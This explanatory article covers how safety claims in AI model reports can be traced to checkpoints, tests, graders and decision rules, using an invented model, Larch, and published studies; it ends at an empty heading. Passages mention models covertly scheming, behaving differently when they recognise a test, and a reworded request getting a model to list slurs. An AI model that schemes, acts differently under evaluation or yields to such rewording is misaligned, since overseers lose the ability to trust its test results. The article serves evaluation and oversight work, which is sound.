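# How AI Safety Claims Can Be Traced to the Methods Behind Them

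## What a safety claim is and what it means to trace one

When an AI company releases a large model, it usually publishes a document about how it tested the model and what risks it found. We call this document a *model report*, though companies may call it a model card, system card or safety card. Much of a model report consists of test results, but some sentences go further and state that the model is safe enough to release, that it falls below a danger threshold, or that the company has adequately reduced some risk. These statements are *safety claims*. A safety claim is *traceable* if a reader can follow it back, step by step, to the system tested, the test, the scoring and the rule used to draw a conclusion from the score.

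### Where model reports came from and who relies on them

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a one- or two-page record. Their two worked examples were for single-purpose models, one for detecting smiling faces and one for detecting toxic comments. The card had nine sections, including intended uses, evaluation data and caveats. They wanted separate performance figures for each group of people, because researchers had found that commercial face recognition made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. They expected the readers to include policymakers and organisations deciding whether to adopt a model.

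The documents then grew longer. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) counts one page each for OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 cards, about 60 for its GPT-5 card of August 2025, and more than 200 for Anthropic's card on Claude Opus 4.6. The cards also came to cover more, since a system card describes the safeguards and other machinery around a model as well as the model itself. Some documentation now also comes as addenda to existing cards. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, so a reader tracing a claim about one model may have to start in another model's card.

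Developers use these reports to justify their own releases. Many have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a *threshold*, a set level of capability or risk, and they state in the report whether the model has reached it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for instance, describes the first general-purpose model with mitigations for "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level that OpenAI defines itself.

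Regulators also read them. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, commit to sending model reports to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting information and recalling models, began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

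In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director told US federal agencies to ask vendors for model, system or data cards whenever they buy a language model (Vought, 2025). He wanted the cards as evidence of truthfulness and political neutrality. The request was not about dangerous capabilities, and a vendor could meet it with a card that contains no traceable safety claim.

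### Results and safety claims

"The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" describes a test result, while "The model is safe enough to release" is a judgement about what to do. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, offers a rule for separating the two. A claim is normative, and therefore a safety claim, if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses it to argue for a deployment decision, a threshold crossing or the adequacy of mitigations. A number that its authors never use in that way stays descriptive. The rule considers a statement's likely use, whatever its authors intended.

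Whether a sentence is a safety claim depends on how it is used. Vishwarupe and colleagues list a 94% refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, as an example of a safety claim, but by their own rule it becomes one only when somebody relies on it to make a decision. In a company's model report, a reader can check this by finding the number in the results and seeing whether it appears again in the summary or in the reasons for release. If it does, the claim now depends on the assumptions that the test prompts resemble what real users will ask and that answering the other 6% is tolerable.

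Calling a mitigation sufficient is a safety claim, while saying that a company has installed it only states a fact about the system.

### The chain from decision to checkpoint

Suppose a company publishes this statement about an invented model, Larch: "Larch is below our threshold for cyberattack capability and is safe to release." A full trace of this statement has nine links.

| Link | What the reader needs to find | In the case of Larch |
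|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the company did on the strength of the claim | Released Larch to the public |
| Claim | The exact conclusion | "Below our threshold for cyberattack capability" |
| Threshold | The level at which the decision would change | Success in 50% of attempts |
| Score | The number, and the rule for computing it | 35%, averaged over all attempts |
| Grading | The *grader* (the person or model that scores answers) and its criteria | A second language model marked each attempt |
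| Raw outputs | What the model actually did | 400 transcripts: 140 successes, 130 failures, 130 refusals |
| Test items | The tasks | 40 simulated break-ins, ten attempts at each |
| Elicitation | The prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing effort used to bring out full ability | A plain prompt and a command line, with refusal training left on |
| Checkpoint | The saved version of the model that took the test | One from three weeks before release |

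Everything in the right-hand column could be accurate, and a reader who saw only the published sentence would still know very little.

Readers need to know what decision a safety claim supports before they can judge whether the evidence is good enough, because a score that justifies a trial with fifty vetted customers may not justify a public release. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) gives a formal condition that the evidence must meet. Let *E(s)* be the test evidence about a system *s*, and *D(s)* the deployment action that suits it. The evidence settles the action only if *E(s)* = *E(t)* implies *D(s)* = *D(t)* for every pair of systems *s* and *t*. Two systems with the same evidence but different actions are called "benchmark twins", and they prove that the evidence leaves out something the decision depends on. An obvious twin for Larch is a model that also scored 35% but never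 refused, and failed the rest for lack of skill.

Vague wording in the claim hides how little the test covered. Larch worked alone on its 40 tasks, so the result gives no direct evidence of how much it would help a skilled human attacker. Outsiders also need the company's 50% threshold to judge whether 35% is high or low, and even then they may not know whether the company set that threshold before or after seeing the result.

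The scoring rule can decide the outcome by itself. If the company had counted a task as solved when any one of the ten attempts succeeded, the same transcripts might have given 22 tasks out of 40, or 55%, which is above the threshold. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, found a similar effect when they reanalysed real results from AgentDojo, a test of attacks on AI agents. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded about 21% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented but disputed rule for what to count, the figures were 32% and 20%, reversing the two models' order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both rules. Readers need the underlying outcomes, not just the score, to work out which conclusions hold under a different rule.

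Grading errors can be large. If Larch's grader had wrongly failed 60 transcripts, the true score would be 50%. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful requests that two models had refused, and used automatic classifiers to flag cases where a model now complied. The classifiers flagged 312 cases, of which human reviewers confirmed 19 as real compliance with a request that was still harmful. These errors exaggerated the danger, but a grader can also understate it.

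Only the raw outputs reveal Larch's 130 refusals. Leave those out and it succeeded in 140 of 270 genuine attempts, or 52%.

A reader can't identify the exact test items from a benchmark's name alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for which the company had turned a published multiple-choice benchmark into open-ended questions. OpenAI gave a good reason for the change (the new version was harder and more realistic), but a reader who looked up the original would have found a different test. Faulty items are even harder to spot from outside. If the simulated server was broken in 12 of Larch's 40 tasks, no model could have scored above 70%.

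Elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's capabilities, and it helps distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that wasn't tested hard enough. Larch's testers left its refusal training on, so an attacker who gets around the refusals has a more capable system than the one described in the report.

The last link is the checkpoint, which readers often can't identify even from a long report. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, point out that the card doesn't link the scores to a particular dated version. They found that none of the nine providers they examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model on sale is the one that was evaluated.

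### Traceable, reproducible, valid, true

These four properties are easy to run together, and a claim can have one without the others.

*Reproducibility* means that someone else can rerun the evaluation and get a compatible result. Qin and Tong took 124 evaluations from Inspect Evals, a large public collection of tests that researchers can run themselves, and tried to reconstruct the historical claims behind them. They succeeded for 14. The other 110 lacked some necessary evidence, most often a reliable link between the records and the claim, or the results for the systems being compared. Qin and Tong don't generalise from this count, which describes one collection on one date, but their reasoning applies more widely. A fresh run produces new evidence about a new event, so it can't show how somebody reached last year's conclusion. Conversely, McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very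 detailed report may not allow replication, because the company may have tested a private version of the model.

*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what the claim is about. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats validity as a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. That inference can include a decision rule, such as "if the model scores *s* on this task, do *d(s)* for this purpose". Larch's 35% may be a valid basis for "solves about a third of these exercises when asked plainly" but a poor one for "cannot carry out a serious attack". *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can reduce validity even when every record is in order, because the model may behave differently once people are using it. Traceability doesn't fix these problems, but it lets a reader see which inference the company made and object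 to it.

A claim can also be traceable and false. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model tends to abstain on a standard test of social bias, and that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues could trace this claim to a test. When they asked the model for slurs against one ethnic group, it refused. When they reworded the request and changed the group, it supplied a list in all five attempts. Anthropic could answer that the claim concerned only the bias test, which is fair on a narrow reading. The dispute is about the scope of a single clause, and it is possible only because that clause can be traced to a named test.

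True but untraceable claims are common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) gives the statement that a model "may generate harmful content" as a typical line from the cards of *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The statement is true of nearly every language model, and a buyer can do nothing with it because it isn't based on a test protocol or an observed failure.

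### The evidential inversion

In most of machine learning, the more important a result is, the more its authors are expected to share code and data. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in frontier AI safety, the claims with the greatest consequences often have the least evidence that anyone can inspect. They call this reversal the *evidential inversion* and break it down by type of claim.

| Type of claim | Consequence | Current reproducibility | Form |
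|---|---|---|---|
| Standard machine-learning result (image recognition on ImageNet) | Low to moderate | High: code, weights and a fixed test set | Descriptive |
| Capability benchmark (exam-style questions in MMLU) | Moderate | Moderate: prompts often public | Descriptive |
| Safety evaluation (HarmBench pass rate) | High | Low: a summary statistic only | Normative |
| Red-team summary (expert probing for help with weapons of mass destruction) | Very high | Minimal: prose without a protocol | Normative |
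| Conclusion about systemic risk in a model card | Governance-defining | Near zero: no traceable method | Normative |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements. They draw on two published transparency indexes, but come with no procedure that would lead another person to the same entries. The upper rows are also typical of academic papers and the bottom row of company documents, so some of the gap may come from who is writing rather than how much is at stake.

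Khuu and colleagues provide evidence against the simple argument that companies write least about the gravest risks. They identified 74 claims in the GPT-5 card and traced them to 22 requirements that the card implies without stating. The requirement on chemical and biological capabilities, surely among the most consequential, had 29 supporting claims, more than any other. Fairness had one, a score on a bias benchmark. But much of the sensitive test content and the evaluation code behind it was confidential, and half of the evidence concerned safeguards. The argument holds up better as a claim about what outsiders can inspect than about how much companies write.

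The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits that narrower version. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment based on *first-party evaluation*, meaning tests by the developer. The UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute added *third-party evaluation*, meaning tests by organisations independent of the developer. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure at the time, but they found that key sections were redacted and that third parties could not reproduce the safety-relevant claims.

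There is a good reason for some of this secrecy, since the prompts that test whether a model can help build a weapon may themselves help someone build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and propose matching the level of disclosure to the hazard. They would also ask authors for a *claim inventory*, which lists every safety claim with its scope, its evidence and who may see that evidence, and a *scope statement*, which records the system tested, the environment, the components and the known uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show an independent body any details too dangerous to publish, and then publish that body's statement. Such a statement is one form of *attestation*, which is a third party's signed statement or a cryptographic proof that the undisclosed evidence is as described. If even confidential review is impossible, Vishwarupe and colleagues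 would have the company weaken the claim and no longer use it to support a statement that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

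## Stating the claim, its scope and what would refute it

In its claim about Larch, the company didn't define "cyberattack capability", name the version of the model it meant, or say what result would have stopped the release. These omissions weaken the claim however well the company ran its test. A developer can settle all three points in writing before testing begins, when nobody yet knows which wording will suit the results.

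### From claims to requirements

Engineers write *requirements*, which are statements of what a system must do, worded so that they can be checked. Khuu and colleagues worked backwards from the claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 card to the requirements those claims imply. Two annotators marked the claims, settled doubtful cases with a third expert, and wrote the implied requirements as sentences beginning "GPT-5 shall".

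Vague wording is easy to spot in this form. A test could refute the requirement that GPT-5 shall hallucinate less often than earlier models, but not the requirement that it shall "minimize" disallowed content, because OpenAI could call any rate minimal. "GPT-5 shall be fair" can't be tested either, because OpenAI didn't define fairness. Another requirement, on users' emotional dependency, described research that OpenAI intended to do, and Khuu and colleagues found no evidence for it in the card. Comparisons with earlier models can be tested, but a model that is safer than its predecessor may still be dangerous.

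Khuu and colleagues then drew a diagram for some requirements, linking a conclusion to a strategy and the strategy to evidence. For fairness the diagram has three boxes, which are "GPT-5 is fair", "benchmarking model biases" and the benchmark result. The diagram for chemical and biological capabilities is far larger and shows that OpenAI treated the two subjects differently under a single heading. The chemical half rests on one threshold assessment and the safeguards, while the biological half has three further lines of testing. A developer who had written two requirements instead of one would have noticed the difference before publishing.

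The researchers inferred these requirements from one card without interviewing the people who wrote it. That is a good reason for developers to write the requirements themselves.

### The claim inventory, field by field

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors submit a claim inventory with their finished paper. But authors can fill in most of its fields before the test, and readers can then compare that early version with the final one. Here is how the company might have filled in the inventory for Larch.

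| Field | What goes in it | Entry for Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Each safety claim in the document, listed separately | "Below our threshold for cyberattack capability"; "safe to release" |
| Scope | The system and conditions that the claim covers | The four-part statement described below |
| Evidence needed | Everything a reviewer would need to check the claim | Tasks, transcripts, grading instructions, model version, reasons for the 50% threshold |
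| Disclosure tier | Whether the evidence is public, open to confidential review, or closed to both | Scoring code public; break-in tasks for confidential review |
| Uncertainty | Doubts that come from limited access, later changes to the model, elicitation, or differences between test and use | Tested three weeks before release, with a plain prompt and refusals left on |

Splitting the published sentence in two helps. The 40 tasks provide evidence about the first half, but whether the model is "safe to release" also depends on every other risk it might pose, and the company has offered no evidence about those.

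The evidence field works as a list of what to save. For a refusal rate, Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for the prompts, the grading protocol, the scoring criteria and the model version. For a conclusion drawn from expert probing, they ask for the protocol, the threshold and the reasons for choosing that threshold. They note that developers almost never publish those reasons. They estimate that a full inventory takes several hours.

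### The scope statement

The first part of the scope statement identifies the system. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish between a training checkpoint, a checkpoint representative of the launch version, a version with its refusals relaxed, a stand-in for the deployed system, and the production configuration that customers use. The second part identifies the environment, which may be offline, live, or a protected copy of the live system. The third lists the components present during the test, such as elicitation, scoring, monitoring, output processing, and escalation to a human. The fourth records the known uncertainty, including the grader's error rate, evaluation awareness, and any differences between the test and real use. If the scope statement is missing, Vishwarupe and colleagues would label the claim "scope-limited", however much else is disclosed.

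The system and the components matter because developers often test a bare model and then sell a product built around it. The product usually includes a *scaffold*, software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools or divides up its work. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same safety questions to six models, both directly and through three simple scaffolds, and collected 60,112 scored answers. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and then combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

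The averages also hid large differences between models. On questions testing whether a model flatters its user's opinions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This is partly because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it passed on the sub-questions, which changed the test. Some of the difference in scores may therefore not reflect a change in the models' behaviour. Even so, a developer can't assume that a bare model's score applies to the product, and has to either test the product or limit the claim to the bare model.

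### Three claims and what they can support

Vishwarupe and colleagues include an invented submission about a model, Frontier-7B, which its developer has trained to refuse requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The submission contains three claims.

C1 is that the trained model does not exceed the CCL-3 threshold ("medium uplift") on 2,400 private prompts, where uplift is the extra help an attacker gets from the model. For C2, the source states that training "reduces" the refusal rate on a public set of harmful requests from 71% to 94%, but this is an increase of 23 points (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 26.7). C3 is that 90 days of monitoring after deployment suggest no escalation of incidents.

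| Claim | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | One launch candidate stayed below the threshold when asked these questions directly | That the model stays below it when working as an agent with tools |
| C2 | Training made the model refuse more of these public prompts | That the model has become less capable of helping |
| C3 | Background information about one period of use | A decision to release the model |

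According to C1's scope statement, the developer tested it offline, with refusals relaxed and all safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to measure capability, because an attacker may get past both. But the testers asked only direct questions and used no agent scaffold, so in that respect they gave the model less help than an attacker might.

None of the three claims supports the invented paper's title, "Constitutional Refusal Training Reduces CBRN Uplift on Frontier-7B Below Critical Capability Threshold". C1 has no measurement from before the training, and the testers relaxed the refusals that the training produced. C2 compares the model before and after training, but it measures refusals, not uplift. A reader can find this mismatch only because the inventory lists the claims separately.

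The scope statement also has a fault. Under "uncertainty", the developer wrote that it had not estimated the grader's error rate, but the confidential panel that reviews C1 reports that the grader disagreed with most human judges on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. At that rate, the grader would have misjudged about 190 of the 2,400 prompts. Whether this threatens C1 depends on how close the score was to the threshold, and the example gives neither the score nor the threshold.

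### Deciding in advance what would refute the claim

Company safety policies usually describe their thresholds in words. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy CBRN weapons. A test produces a number, so the developer needs a rule for deciding which numbers meet the description.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend starting from the decision the evaluation will inform. Their example is an official deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help people attack critical infrastructure. The official worries about software developers who already work at such sites. They can program and know the site, but they lack the ability to move through a network from one machine to the next, so that is the capability to test.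 One possible threshold is doing this with a high probability of evading standard security software. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough that experts would agree from the results whether the model had crossed it. They want any arguments about the threshold to happen during design, before there are results.

For Larch, the rule might have read as follows. Testers will use a version of Larch that doesn't refuse. If the average success rate is 50% or more, the company will conclude that Larch has the capability. It will conclude that Larch lacks the capability only if the whole margin of error lies below 50%. Any other result is undecided, and the company will apply its stronger safeguards while it tests further. If more than 5% of attempts end in refusals or technical faults, the test doesn't count. Larch refused in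 130 of its 400 attempts, so under this rule the company could not have used the 35% score.

The requirement about the margin of error guards against the common mistake of treating a failure to detect a danger as proof that there is none. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 with access to language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. But so few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. A company that set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate could not have used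 this result to rule out such an increase.

Gringras avoided the problem by setting a margin of two percentage points in advance and checking whether the uncertainty range for each scaffold's average effect fell entirely within it. Two of the three scaffolds met this test, which is positive evidence that their average effects are small.

### Preregistration

A rule that is kept private won't persuade anyone. *Preregistration* means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after a 2015 project repeated a large set of published studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats. One cause was that researchers had many defensible ways to run and analyse a study, and could keep trying them until one gave a significant result.

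Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that AI experiments are more exposed to this because another run takes seconds and costs cents. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a model's estimates, varying the model, the prompts and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported a strong human-like bias, no bias or the opposite bias. Safety testers can make the same choices, and their employers usually prefer a particular result.

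Her template includes the exact model version, the full prompts, limits on computing effort and retries, the grader's instructions, how refusals are treated, and the decision rule. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, adds the performance the testers expect and a check that the items and scoring code work. This check would catch a broken server before it lowered any scores.

Few safety testers do any of this. Gringras, who registered his own study, calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publication venues don't require it, and that researchers who have tried it report more stress and longer projects but on the whole recommend it.

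A plan's date is more credible if an outsider can confirm it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open language models, the researchers computed a *hash* of their plan before the main run. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The researchers acknowledge that they vouched for this record themselves. Their only outside timestamp shows that the plan existed before grading, and by then the models had already produced some of their answers. A developer who wants to be believed should therefore give the hash to an outsider before the first run. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, so this also works for tests too dangerous to publish.

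Registration doesn't guarantee a good test. Gringras found that the questions he had registered to measure flattery instead tested factual knowledge about AI. He registered a replacement set in an addendum, kept the old questions as a control, and published a table of his departures from the plan, which lets readers judge each change.

Critics object that a fixed plan may stop testers from finding unforeseen risks, which often turn up when someone is just trying things out. Vaccaro accepts the concern and replies that researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. Hong and colleagues did this. After their registered comparison found no significant difference, they pooled all the tasks in a new analysis and estimated that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They called this analysis post hoc, so readers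 know to treat the result as a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

In safety work, the weight given to the two labels should also depend on whether the result is alarming or reassuring. If a tester finds a dangerous ability by chance, the developer should act on it at once, whether or not the test was registered. A reassuring result found by trying several analyses should not count towards ruling out a danger.

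Another objection is that testers can explore first and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's template asks them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A dishonest tester could still lie, but the false statement would be on record.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows what can happen without a fixed rule for what would refute a claim. To rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, five people initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly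 answered the question.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but pointed out that following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias the result. The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so the risk could have been large even if everyone had chosen it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence. Anthropic kept its threshold but decided how to interpret the answers after seeing them, which can have the same effect as moving the threshold. A rule written beforehand could have required follow-up with all 16 or with none.

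### Safety cases

A decision rule covers one test, while a release usually depends on several tests and the assumptions connecting them. A *safety case* sets out the whole argument. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, according to the standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Safety cases began in Britain's safety-critical industries, and people now write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers keep them up to date until the system goes out of service.

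A small one for Larch might look like this:

- Claim: people using Larch through the company's app can't use it to break into a defended network.
- Argument: a break-in would need both a capable model and an app that lets the request through, so the claim holds if either is missing.
  - Sub-claim A: Larch lacks the skill. Evidence: its scores on realistic break-ins, with refusals removed and attack tools supplied.
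  - Sub-claim B: the app blocks such requests. Evidence: the results of hired attackers who tried to get around its filters.
- Grounds for withdrawing the claim: a new tool raises the scores past the threshold, somebody finds a reliable way around the filters, or the company offers Larch outside the app.

Google DeepMind published a case of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need both a high level of stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and offered test results to show that it lacked at least one of them.

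In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a review that took six outside reviewers about four person-months. They praise DeepMind for being unusually explicit in the safety case, but found its claim underspecified. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm". It was unclear whether "the model" included tools, memory and guardrails, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment.

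The reviewers also disputed DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which DeepMind had concluded that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues cited two accidents. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers had chosen as the threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike failure exceeded it, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. DeepMind could reply that neither accident was sabotage, but the CrowdStrike failure does show that one change can cause severe harm without any stealth.

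Barrett and colleagues found that the test results gave moderate support to the narrow conclusion that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support to the conclusion that it lacked the stealth that matters in deployment. They also wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate the case, because the argument depends on the absence of some abilities that developers are working to improve.

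Anthropic has published similar arguments about sabotage by its own models. The first, in 2025, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the argument also applied to future models within a stated scope. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Like C3, this evidence came after the release, so Anthropic could not have had it when deciding to release the model.

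## Running the evaluation so that the result can be traced

Once a developer has fixed its claim and decision rule, it runs the test, which is its only chance to save some of the information a reader will later need. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran fourteen public benchmarks on three models and compared the scores item by item with the official records. On one reasoning benchmark, the official record gave zeros to Pythia, an open-weight model. The saved outputs were blank, so the zeros came from a fault in running the model and did not measure its reasoning. In the rerun, Pythia produced answers and scored slightly above zero. On another benchmark, they could not compare scores item by item because the same setup had selected different test items the second time. Neither problem could be detected from the scores alone.

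### What to fix and what to keep

The main US guidance on running such tests is AI 800-2, a voluntary document that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released as a draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft on another kind of test, uplift studies. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

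In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators that builds on the January draft. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping full logs of the model's work and the grader's, along with the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the test code. It excludes tests of safeguards and leaves the special problems of testing agents to other documents, so a company running something like Larch's break-ins would have to adapt it.

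For a safety claim, a tester should fix the following before the run, or record it as it happens.

| Item | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | A hash of the model's parameters, or the provider's dated version name | The company applies the score to a different version |
| System prompt | The full text of the model's standing instructions | Nobody can tell whether a line in it caused the refusals |
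| Safeguards | Which filters, monitors and refusal training were active | A blocked model passes for an incapable one |
| Tools and scaffolding | The code, the list of tools and the network access | The product has tools that the tested model lacked |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, reasoning effort and attempts per item | A rerun gives a different score and nobody knows why |
| Token and time limits | The limits, and every attempt that hit one | Running out of time looks like a lack of skill |
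| Test set | Its version and a hash of the exact items | Two scores with the same label come from different questions |
| Transcripts | Every input, output and tool call | Blank answers count as wrong ones |
| Grader | Its version, its instructions and each verdict | Nobody can estimate its error rate |
| Exclusions and reruns | Each attempt dropped or repeated, with the reason | Testers can drop the attempts they dislike |

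Only someone who holds the model's parameters can compute their hash. An outside tester who reaches the model over the internet has to rely on the version name and should also record which company was running the model. The network warns that the same model's capabilities can differ materially between providers, for instance because one has compressed the parameters or limited how much text the model can take in. It suggests trying a few test items first and comparing the results with published scores, since a large gap may mean the setup is faulty.

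Transcripts are needed even when every setting has been saved, because the settings may not be enough to recreate a particular answer. The temperature setting controls how random the model's choice of words is, but answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers process requests in batches.

Testers often have good reasons to drop or repeat an attempt, such as a server crash or the model finding a solution file left in the test environment. But rerunning only the failures can raise a score and never lower it, while rerunning only the successes has the opposite effect. If Larch's testers had looked for technical faults only among its 140 successes, they could have lowered its 35% score further below the threshold, even with a sound reason for each exclusion. Testers should write down the grounds for exclusion beforehand, apply them to every attempt, and report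 the score with and without the excluded attempts.

### What an Inspect log contains

Software can collect most of this automatically. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, produces a log of each run. Batzner and colleagues, who wrote a program to convert these logs, describe six main parts:

- `eval` has the task, the dataset, the model's name, the software versions and the generation settings.
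- `plan` has the steps that the framework took the model through.
- `results` has the overall scores.
- `stats` has the times and summary counts.
- `samples` has the full trace of each item.
- `reductions` has the value for each item after the framework has combined repeated attempts.

The last part would matter for Larch, because the same attempts gave either 35% or 55% depending on how the company combined them.

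An item's trace can include the tool calls, the number of tokens, the reason the model stopped and any errors. It may also contain a more exact model name than the one the tester typed. A tester who asks for "gpt-4o-mini" through Microsoft's Azure service may see in the trace that the answers came from gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. A reader needs that date to connect a score to a checkpoint, and it's easy to lose if the tester copies only the main settings into a report.

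A log can record only what passes through the framework, so it won't include a tester's reasons for abandoning a run or list a filter on the provider's own servers as a setting. The network recommends labelling each log to show whether it belongs to a debugging run, a development run or the final test. A developer should also keep a numbered list of all its runs. Otherwise somebody could run the test five times, publish the most convenient result and delete the other four logs, leaving a genuine log that doesn't reveal the other runs.

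### What the Every Eval Ever schema adds

Inspect is one of several frameworks, and their logs are incompatible, which causes confusion. Researchers reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the exam-style benchmark MMLU because they had used different software to run it. Every Eval Ever is a shared format, or *schema*, for recording results from any source. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for Inspect and two other frameworks, and a public database that covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks by May 2026.

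A record has four blocks, which cover the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores. An optional companion file contains the individual answers. The source block records whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test. The score block gives the meaning of the number, including whether lower is better. The meaning can differ even between results with the same name. For example, one program gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of 5.47, and another gave it 8.79. The underlying calculation was identical, but one program averaged over tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and the other over whole words.

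The link to the companion file is the most useful part of the record for tracing a safety claim. The record can include the file's checksum and number of rows, so a reader can detect whether anybody has changed or removed answers since the tester made the record. When an Inspect log contains the grader's name and instructions, the converter copies those too. The database also keeps conflicting results side by side. Once the maintainers have accepted a record, contributors can't alter it and must file a correction or retraction instead.

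A record can meet the schema's requirements and still be nearly useless for tracing a claim. The schema requires the date the record was created, but the companion file, the generation settings and the date of the test are optional. Batzner and colleagues made them optional so that the database could accept older results with missing details. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature. The schema also has no main field for active safeguards or excluded attempts. A safety tester can put these under "additional details", but other people's software won't look for them there. A regulator or buyer using the schema should therefore specify which optional fields a developer must fill in.

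### Recording effort when the claim is that a capability is absent

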